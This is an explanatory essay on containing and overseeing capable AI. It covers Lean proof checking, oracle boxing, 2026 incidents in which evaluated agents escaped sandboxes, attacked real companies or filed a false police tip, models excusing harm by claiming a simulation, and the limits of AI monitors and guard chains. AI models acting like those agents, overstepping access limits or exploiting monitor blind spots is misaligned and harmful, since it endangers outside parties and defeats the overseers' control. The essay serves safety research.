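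On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, about 850 times van Doorn's estimate for the kernel. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted every step. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checker nanoda went through the full proof in under 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

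No proof checker could have found this proof or could explain why it works, so in this task the guard can be far less capable than the system it judges. The check also involved containment in the ordinary sense, because Lean code can run commands during compilation. Lean's reference manual recommends compiling potentially malicious proofs in a sandbox, exporting the result as plain data, and checking that data outside the sandbox, where the original code can't interfere. The communities checked the Riemann proof using this kind of export.

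People still have to understand the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a formula that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement takes about a line and experts had already vetted it in Mathlib. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on some 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

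A checked proof may also differ from the argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. They also showed that no algorithm can reliably resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose, a task that is in a precise sense harder than the halting problem. The machine-checked theorem is still proved, but the check does not show that the written proof is correct.

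In containment, the policy a program must satisfy corresponds to the statement of a theorem. The policy "this program sends data only to addresses on an approved list" can probably be made precise in a few lines, but nobody knows how to do the same for "this program does no harm".

The checker can also contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

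In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence against relying on independent checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura described several such cases. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is evidently worth having, though it doesn't guarantee that every error will be caught.

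Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that such bugs had been rare for years, until AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. He had not seen an agent exploit one without being explicitly asked to, but the bugs were exploitable, so he had Claude write a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that the official kernel checked that proof, but that con-leche is "not bulletproof" because the software that compiles it may have bugs. Lean's developers therefore also supply a version in a different programming language.

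Although it took a very capable AI to build a better guard, this doesn't start the regress, because people only have to trust the official kernel, some ordinary software and the consistency of set theory. They don't have to trust Claude's work on con-leche, any more than its work on the Riemann hypothesis. Better AI makes flaws in the kernel and the software easier to find, for attackers and for the people fixing them, but it doesn't make the guard itself dangerous.

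### Systems that only answer questions

Most useful work doesn't come with a proof. A more general proposal is an oracle AI, a confined system that only answers questions. The Oxford paper argues that people would agree much more easily on what makes an oracle safe than on what makes an agent safe. Libertarians and communists would give an agent very different values, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

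Operators could restrict an oracle to three answers: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, which leaves little room for persuasion. Allowing the oracle to give a probability to three digits raises this to about 10 bits. Information also accumulates over repeated questions, since 20 three-way answers can form 3²⁰, or nearly 3.5 billion, different sequences. The limit therefore slows manipulation but doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't ensure that the answers are true, and a single false "yes" to the question of whether a drug is safe could kill many people.

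The Oxford paper suggests checking a random sample of answers to questions that people could have solved themselves, given time. The checkers should choose the sample only after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot tell which answers they will check. If an oracle gives false answers 0.3% of the time, the chance that 1,000 random checks find none is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A weak guard can therefore put a fairly tight limit on how often a much stronger system lies. But if the system tells one lie in a million answers and saves it for the question that matters most, 1,000 checks have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. The method also gives no direct evidence about questions too hard for people to answer, which are the main reason to build such an oracle.

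In a 2010 essay on the prospect of superhuman AI, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a completely leakproof system would be pointless, because people must at least observe a system to get any use from it, and observing it lets information out. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes a computer buried under a dozen metres of concrete with nobody allowed near it as "safe, but useless".

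### The human reader

According to the Oxford paper, persuasion is likely to be the remaining way out once the box is physically secure. Its evidence is five games in which Yudkowsky played the confined AI. The gatekeepers could talk to him only by text and would receive $10 if they kept him in, but three of the five let him out. In a later account on the book's website, Yudkowsky recalls winning $20 in one such game and denies using any trick, such as paying the gatekeeper to concede. Five games played for small sums are weak evidence of how trained staff would behave when guarding something they believed to be dangerous.

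Better evidence now comes from studies of actual AI. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money to a good cause is a much smaller step than breaking a security rule, so these results don't show that an AI could persuade a guard to break one. But few guards argue better than debate champions, so a developer should not count on its staff to out-argue an AI.

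A guard who bases decisions on what the system says seems to need more judgement as the system gets more persuasive. Babcock and colleagues would forbid two-way conversation with an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence, and above a higher level they would handle even its log files with great care. In later guidelines, they propose research on communication protocols that provably keep messages too simple to manipulate anyone.

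It may be simpler to take the decision away from the person who reads the system's output. Banks fit time locks to their vaults so that no threat or plea can make an employee open them at night. Similarly, an operator who has no means of connecting a system to the internet cannot be talked into doing it.

This protects the box but doesn't control what people do with the answers. The book's website describes a hypothetical AI that may talk only to a woman named Alice, who follows its instructions to build technology that no human could have invented. Alice carries out many steps she doesn't understand, which lets the AI act in the physical world through her. It doesn't need to persuade her to break any rule, because following its advice is her job.

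The argument that useful output is dangerous is strong for inventions that nobody can check, but it doesn't hold for all useful output. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem that Alpöge's AI proved even if they don't trust the AI. Most valuable work can be checked only in part. A clinical trial can test a drug without anyone understanding how its designer found it, but a two-year trial would miss harm that appears after ten years.

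### Why developers grant access anyway

If Anyone Builds It considers the debate about boxing AI largely out of date, because developers no longer try to isolate their systems. Fifteen years ago, sceptics assumed nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom to act. Companies now connect their models to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email, because this makes the products more useful. A company that held back would risk losing to a less careful competitor.

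In 2026, Anthropic's engineers wrote that a year earlier they would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access had since become routine. They explained that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, the benefits lost by not using them grow until they outweigh the risk, provided the company can make the products safe enough.

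Developers have largely given up isolating the system as a whole, though Anthropic, for one, still restricts what its agents can reach. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues foresaw the pressure to weaken containment, warning that if a container was too awkward to use, a researcher would eventually break something essential to its security to get around a limitation.

Anthropic's engineers divide the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. They report that better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing with the agents' capabilities and access. If failures became ten times rarer but each did a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage would be ten times as large.

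## Testing a dangerous capability before knowing how to contain it

Developers need a container for a model before they can find out how strong that container must be, because finding out requires them to build the model, get it to perform as well as it can, and often switch off safeguards that would lower its test score.

### Inside a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, which may be far more than it normally does. For hacking, evaluators often use capture-the-flag challenges. They hide a piece of secret information, the "flag", on another machine and instruct the model to break in and retrieve it. A typical evaluation has five steps:

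1. The developer trains the model. Agents learn partly by running commands in practice tasks, so the model is already working in sandboxes at this point.
2. The developer or an outside firm builds an imitation network for the model to attack, with some tasks hard enough to defeat the best models.
3. The developer switches off its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers in the public product. If they stayed on, the score would partly measure the filters.
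4. The model attempts the tasks, often many times and with a large budget for reasoning.
5. The developer uses the scores to decide which safeguards the model needs.

The developer relies on the container in steps 1 and 4 but learns only in step 5 how strong it needed to be. In the Hugging Face case, the problem started in step 1. OpenAI later found that agents had been getting around limits on communication and internet access during training runs in May and June, before the July evaluation.

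Some of the safeguards missing from that evaluation, such as a monitor that alerts a person when the model strays outside the test, would not have affected the score. A filter that blocks the model from writing attacks would have made it look less capable than it is. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in many large training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company has used this incident to refine its monitoring techniques.

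This circular problem is most severe when the capability being tested is hacking, because skill at finding software flaws helps a model get out of a sandbox, while skill at designing proteins doesn't. So the better a model does on a hacking test, the less reason there is to trust the sandbox.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, a series of tests that had affected real people and organisations came to light:

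- OpenAI (2026) was measuring several models' hacking ability in July when agents broke into Hugging Face and used four accounts on other services, and its own alert came nine days after they first got into Hugging Face accounts.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems during a capture-the-flag exercise in January, and Anthropic discovered this in August.
- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company in four runs of another such exercise and reached several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic discovered in July.
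- Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected partners, affected 15 outside systems during a third exercise, including one at a security company, and Anthropic discovered this in the same July review.
- An internal Anthropic research model broke into one company's application during a fourth exercise, which the July review also uncovered.
- Google's Gemini accessed systems at three organisations during a hacking evaluation in May, and according to Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, the evaluation firm Irregular described a notification in late July.
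- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was comparing two simulated networks when agents began targeting real people and organisations, and AISI's *Incident Report* puts detection at three days after the activity began.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test, and Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, reports that two months passed before anyone noticed.

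Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, count 18 incidents in a wider survey of agents that departed from their instructions. They warn that the record contains only incidents that organisations noticed and chose to disclose, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is.

Anthropic began looking through its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The total counts every such run, whether or not Claude went online, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it finds them. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had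 noticed anything.

The review also missed some transcripts, including those of the January incident. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Raftari concludes that a clean audit is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its records were complete and its search sensitive enough.

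Less serious cases followed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on what it could access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. The company considers the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

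### Misconfigured tests or a defeated container

Most of these incidents are poor evidence for the containment paradox. In Anthropic's four capture-the-flag incidents and the Gemini case, the models were supposed to be working offline, but somebody had left an internet connection open. Anthropic and its evaluation partner didn't know about the connection in their tests, but they could have found it by checking every route to the internet beforehand. That check doesn't require a guard as capable as Claude. Anthropic at first described its incidents as mainly operational failures. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, applies the same explanation to OpenAI's case and argues that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

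In the AISI incident, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to find out what they could do with the tools a human attacker would have, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox. They went beyond their assigned task, but no technical barrier marked its limits. The most serious attempt, to get malicious code into an open-source project, failed because a human maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

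Only OpenAI's incident clearly supports the other reading, in which the capability under test defeats the container. The company had tested and validated its sandbox, but the models got past it by finding flaws that nobody had known about. Finding them took much the same skill that the evaluation was meant to measure.

Even so, there were several ordinary ways to prevent the damage. The sandbox was not fully sealed, because some tasks needed software from outside. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp the significance. Raftari notes that monitoring also picked up suspicious activity on June 27 and that the evaluation continued. Anyone with the authority to stop the test could have acted on those warnings without being able to find the flaws. The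 incident is therefore good evidence that a capable model can defeat carefully tested software, but much weaker evidence that only an equally capable guard could have contained the model.

The October cases fall in between. Claude got around some restrictions, but it was already working on the live web, and Anthropic describes at least one of the flaws it exploited as basic. Restricting one tool does little if the model can get the same result another way.

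Anthropic later withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had accepted that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as they had written in their reasoning. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards whatever let the models continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. The open connection let the models reach outsiders, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them. The connection still matters more than the motive for containment, which is supposed to work whatever a system's aims. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

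### Securing the test itself

The most direct remedy is to secure test environments as carefully as the systems that serve customers. Anthropic had not been doing this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive, begun in April, that temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

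Anthropic now asks outside firms that run hacking tests on its unreleased models to keep the sandbox offline by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Exceptions need separate arrangements. Inside the company, a classifier monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet connections. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It can stay on during a hacking test because it doesn't stop the model from attacking its assigned target.

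These measures take time. AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after the July incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced only on October 1 that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work.

But production standards may not be enough for a capability test. A public product surrounds the model with classifiers, instructions and other controls that the test removes. In an evaluation built after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A test without these controls arguably needs a stronger container than the product does, because the container has more to stop.

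Evaluators can also test in stages. Anthropic's guidelines recommend that the model first look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then try to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, the sandbox should be offline, and ideally the trial should take place inside a second sandbox. The outer barrier doesn't have to support any useful work, so it could simply be an air gap. That may avoid the regress in which nobody knows whether the second sandbox is strong enough either.

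A model's failure to escape in a trial doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure. Suppose a model escapes in one of every 1,000 runs. A trial of 100 runs has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of finding no escapes, but a full evaluation of 10,000 runs would almost certainly include at least one. These figures hold only if the runs are independent, and OpenAI's weren't, because agents in separate runs passed discoveries to one another. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic advises its partners to run long trials.

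Another precaution is to avoid giving models impossible tasks. ExploitGym, the test in OpenAI's incident, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to the sociologist Robert Merton's theory of deviance, in which people under strong pressure to reach a goal find their own means when the legitimate ones are blocked. AISI also found that faulty instructions had led some agents to believe their task had no permitted solution, though others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

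Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to confirm that every challenge can be solved. This removes broken tasks, but it is harder to do for the most difficult ones. To find a model's upper limit, evaluators need tasks at or beyond that limit, and if nobody has solved a task, they may not know whether it is broken or just difficult. OpenAI is training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task seems impossible, which would help whether the task is broken or too difficult, if the models learn to do this reliably.

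### Learning from substitutes

A developer could avoid the most dangerous tests by measuring something safer. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) give Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this by up to 96%, which would lower a 30% rate to about 1.2% at best.

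Siren mainly measures how often a model uses a weakness that the researchers left for it. This is useful because most of the 2026 incidents involved openings that already existed. But a model that never uses a planted weakness might still be able to find an unknown one, so a developer can't use the result to determine how strong a sandbox has to be.

Testing in a simulation is safer still. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments in which cheating was possible, to find out what it would learn from them. The researchers then tested it in scenarios where another language model simulated the result of every command, so it never touched a real target. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, while several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This kind of test can show what a model is inclined to try, but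 not whether a new attack would work on real software, because the language model simulating that software only predicts how it would respond. Testing the capability that most threatens the container therefore requires real programs.

Forecasts from smaller or earlier models would be the most convenient solution, since the developer would know what to prepare for before building the larger model. A promise to test before scaling up further, like the one Anthropic once made in its safety framework, also assumes that capability won't jump too far between tests. AISI's experience is a warning, because it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

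Size alone is also a poor guide to behaviour. The research model that drove most of the Hugging Face incident was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model in the same tests, which played a much smaller part. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, about 3%. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and some of the Mythos runs influenced others. Forecasts of general hacking ability have a better basis, because AISI had already measured a steady rise in how long models could sustain complex attacks. A developer can use this trend and allow for error by building the container for a stronger model than it expects.

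### Models that suspect a test

The capture-the-flag incidents showed that a model may behave worse because it mistakes the real world for a test. People usually worry instead that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether this belief was driving its actions, Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the history leading up to it were much more likely to judge the systems real, so the belief looks at least partly like an excuse for continuing.

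The internal research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real and decided it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most of the researchers' reruns.

Anthropic then simulated a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's replication of the original Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Such actions could reflect a correct judgement that nobody would get hurt, or a habit of reaching that judgement whenever it is convenient. The 30% figure doesn't distinguish between these,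 and Anthropic is cautious about applying its results to the real world.

More realistic tests would make the results easier to interpret, since the model would have less reason to think its actions didn't matter. But realism is hard to fake, and the easiest way to get it is to connect the model to the real internet, which puts outsiders at risk. The model's suspicion of being tested therefore makes the original circular problem worse, because a more informative test may also need stronger containment.

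Evaluators can at least avoid encouraging models to mistake real websites for fake ones. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to think any website they reached was fake. The company now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet", which apply whether or not a connection exists.

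## Watching a system that is faster or more capable than its overseers

Tests cover a limited number of situations, so developers also have to watch a model at work. Agents produce far more than people can read, so AI companies have handed most of the reading to other AI models, called monitors. Somebody then has to find out whether the monitors are any good.

### Why people delegate the watching

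*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises Anthropic's study of its own workforce. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour those employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight on this scale as a problem of allocating attention, since a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds. A common remedy is to have agents pause and ask when an action looks risky, but this gives the agent part of the overseer's job, because it decides which of its actions a person sees.

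People also miss many problems in the actions they do review. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic published alongside a trial of Claude Code with 1,053 paid testers. Human review of the agent's permission requests caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automated check caught 89%. Trained security staff might do much better than people clicking through prompts, but a company would need a great many of them.

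Asking people to review more actions can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets less careful as requests pile up. Software that refers too few actions to the reviewer lets dangerous ones through, but if it refers too many, the reviewer starts approving without reading. In this model, it is therefore safest to refer only some actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the paper does not test it on real people. The assumption is plausible, though. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite research showing that people who watch a reliable system for a long time become less alert to anything abnormal. *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (Neely, 2026) recalls a related problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed in 1983, which is that operators get less practice at stepping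 in as automation improves.

### What an AI monitor leaves for people to do

Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day and one person can review 500. Reviewing everything would take 20,000 people, so the company has an AI monitor read every action instead. The monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions and misses 10% of harmful ones. If 100 of the ten million actions are harmful, the monitor flags 90 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless ones. Reviewing the flagged actions takes about 200 people.

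That is a hundredth of the original staff, but the work is tedious. Only about one flag in 1,100 is genuine, so each reviewer sees a harmful action roughly once every two days and spends the rest of the time dismissing false alarms. The company could have a second monitor check the flagged actions and pass on only those it also flags. If the second monitor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, about 1,000 false alarms remain. Three people can review the remaining flags, of which one in 13 is genuine. But only 81 of the 100 harmful actions now reach a person.

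Reviewers never see the harmful actions that the first monitor missed. The 9.9 million unflagged actions include ten of these, so a person who checked 500 unflagged actions a day at random would find one about every five and a half years. Random checks are therefore impractical for measuring how much a monitor misses when harm is this rare.

Companies measure it with synthetic attacks instead, which are made-up records of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI both use them to test systems in which monitors review transcripts of what internal agents did and people examine the flagged activity. This review is offline, meaning that it happens after the agent has acted, so it can't stop the action. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't tell from the published figures how well either system works.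 Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filtering. In the example above, the company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of attacks, even if reviewers recognised only two thirds of the 81 that reached them and the whole system caught 54%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had independently flagged, which means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

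Machines therefore now do most of the reading, while people judge the flagged cases, decide how to respond and write the synthetic attacks. Writing the attacks may be the hardest of these jobs, because a monitor's score on them is informative only if they resemble what a misaligned agent would do.

### The regress of guards

A company could choose a monitor less capable than the agent. It is easier to trust, since the company has probably used it for longer and it could do less harm. But it may not recognise a harmful action that it could not have thought of. For example, if the agent makes a small change to the code that trains the next model, a monitor that can't work out the effects might mistake the change for a routine fix.

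A monitor as capable as the agent is less likely to have this problem, but then the company needs a reason to trust the monitor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI monitor is exposed to the same risks as the agents it watches. The company could add a second monitor to watch the first, but it would then need a reason to trust that one too.

The regress is less severe than it sounds, because watching a monitor is a narrower job than watching an agent. An agent may hold passwords and change files. A monitor that can only raise alarms has two main ways to fail. It can fail to raise an alarm when it should, or raise so many that people ignore them. People can catch the second failure by counting alarms and test for the first with synthetic attacks, but they can't write attacks subtler than they can devise. If they ask a more capable AI to write better ones, they have to trust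 it not to leave out the attacks that would work. The regress then returns, but in a part of the system that has no access to anything dangerous.

A system that checks an overseer can sometimes be much simpler than the overseer. Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes but needs a driver's constant supervision, and at first it checked only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. After several accidents in which drivers had stopped paying attention, Liu and Xu write, Tesla added a camera in 2021 that tracks the driver's eyes and restricts Autopilot when the driver looks away. The camera cannot drive, but it checks for one well-defined failure in a driver who is far more capable than it is. Checking whether a monitor has understood a thousand lines of code is much harder than checking whether a driver is looking at the road.

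### When two monitors make the same mistakes

For an AI agent, the cheapest capable monitor is often another copy of the same model, but the copy might share the agent's misconceptions. If an agent mistakes a real company's website for part of an exercise, a copy that reads the agent's reasoning may find the same conclusion convincing. Anthropic's tests on copies of Mythos 5 suggest that withholding the agent's history from the monitor can help, even when both are the same model.

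How much a second monitor helps depends on whether its mistakes coincide with the first one's. Suppose the company in the example adds a backup monitor that also reads all ten million actions, and people review anything either monitor flags. Each monitor misses 10 of the 100 harmful actions. The number that both miss is 10 × r, where r is the chance that the second monitor misses an action the first missed.

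- If their errors are independent, r is 10% and both monitors miss only one harmful action.
- If r is 80%, they both miss eight, so the second monitor catches just two more than the first did alone.
- If r is 100%, they both miss all ten and the second monitor adds nothing.

The backup's false alarms still cost money. If they are independent, the total number of false alarms rises to about 199,000 and the company needs nearly 200 more reviewers. In the second case, hiring them would yield only two more catches a day.

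Adding more monitors doesn't fix a blind spot they all share. Suppose that no monitor can recognise five of 100 harmful actions, and that each independently misses one in 19 of the other 95. One monitor misses ten, two together miss about 5.3, and any larger number still misses at least five. A company that tests each monitor separately will find a 10% miss rate for each but won't learn that the errors overlap. To find that out, it has to run the monitors on the same attacks and compare which ones they miss.

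*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found a blind spot in nine language models that had to decide whether to block a request. The clue was whether a stated value was of the right kind for the field requested. All nine did little better than chance. Even when the clue was enough to settle every case, they fell an average of 39.1 points short of the best possible result, which a 20-line program achieved. The more capable models did not have detectably smaller shortfalls, though a sample of nine can reveal only a large effect. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the same models' scores to at least 99.7%.

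On this task, a company would have gained very little by using several of the nine models as backups for one another. A more capable monitor would not have been an obvious remedy either, because the models were able to make the comparison but did not make it on their own. This counts against the claim that a monitor must be as capable as the system it watches, at least for failures that somebody can describe in advance. It is less reassuring about failures that nobody has thought of.

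Monitors can also share a blind spot when each one examines a single agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which collusion or a spreading fault is visible only across many agents. Ten monitors could each read one agent's transcript, correctly find nothing wrong with it, and still miss the problem.

### How oversight changes as the capability gap grows

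*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure how much weaker a guard can be than the system it oversees. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. The researchers had language models play games between a Guard and a Houdini, whose goal is to defeat the Guard's oversight. They ran many pairings of stronger and weaker models and gave each model two Elo ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini.

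Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)). The Guard has a 50% chance of winning if the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance if it is rated 400 points below the Houdini.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They propose that skill at a particular game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum level, extra ability doesn't help. Above it, skill rises in a straight line until the player is as good as anyone can be at that game, then levels off. They tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then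 always reaches 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, even to a superintelligence. If a guard's task levelled off in the same way, a guard that had reached the top level would not need to improve any further.

All four oversight games are more complicated than that. The success rates below are estimates for a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
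|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret killer among them by discussion and voting | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden fault planted in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a story that a third model narrates | Guard | 9.4% |

A Guard at this disadvantage usually loses three of the four games. The higher figure for Debate doesn't show that the Guard does much better there, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

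The results in the third column are more encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, stronger Houdinis did hardly any better than weak ones, while stronger Guards improved. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis were mainly better at writing backdoors that worked, and no better at hiding them. If the matching claim were right, a more capable system should be harder to catch, and these games mostly don't show that. But the games are very different from real oversight. The models were told to play roles, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and a model that can describe an escape may be unable to carry one out. More capable models might also use strategies that none of these tried.

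Engels and colleagues then calculate what happens when people build a chain of guards. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target system. Each step is easier than overseeing the target directly, but every step has to succeed. In the simplest version, a point of general ability is worth one point of skill in either role. Let Δ be the total gap in general ability, n the number of steps and d the Guard's advantage over an equally able Houdini. The chance that the whole chain holds is

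[1/(1 + 10^((Δ/n − d)/400))]ⁿ.

With a gap of 800 points and a game that favours the Guard by 400, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of four steps succeeds 33% of the time. A chain of ten steps succeeds only 23% of the time because it has more opportunities to fail. If the game favours neither side, direct oversight of the same system succeeds 1% of the time and a chain of four steps only 0.3%. A chain of guards therefore helps when guarding is easier than escaping for equally capable players, but without that advantage, adding guards lowers the chance of success.

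These figures may overstate how well the chain works. They depend on the assumption that when a Guard wins, people can trust the model it was overseeing enough to make it the next Guard. They also depend on the steps being independent, but Engels and colleagues note that real steps may depend on one another. Finally, companies keep building new systems. If each new system carries a 10% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of having avoided one falls below half after seven systems (0.9⁷ is about 48%).

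An older experiment suggests that measurements of a guard's ability should include the tools the guard can use. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people difficult questions and a chatbot that was often wrong. People who consulted the chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. But the chatbot was only unreliable, and a tool that deliberately misled its users could make their answers worse.

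*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) considers whether research on oversight can keep up if AI itself does the research. Let A be AI capability, S the capability of oversight and θ the share of AI labour that goes into improving oversight. In one of the paper's examples, S grows at the rate θA/S, so each advance makes the next one harder. If θ stays constant while A grows exponentially, S eventually grows only as the square root of A, so a 100-fold increase in A brings only a tenfold increase in S.

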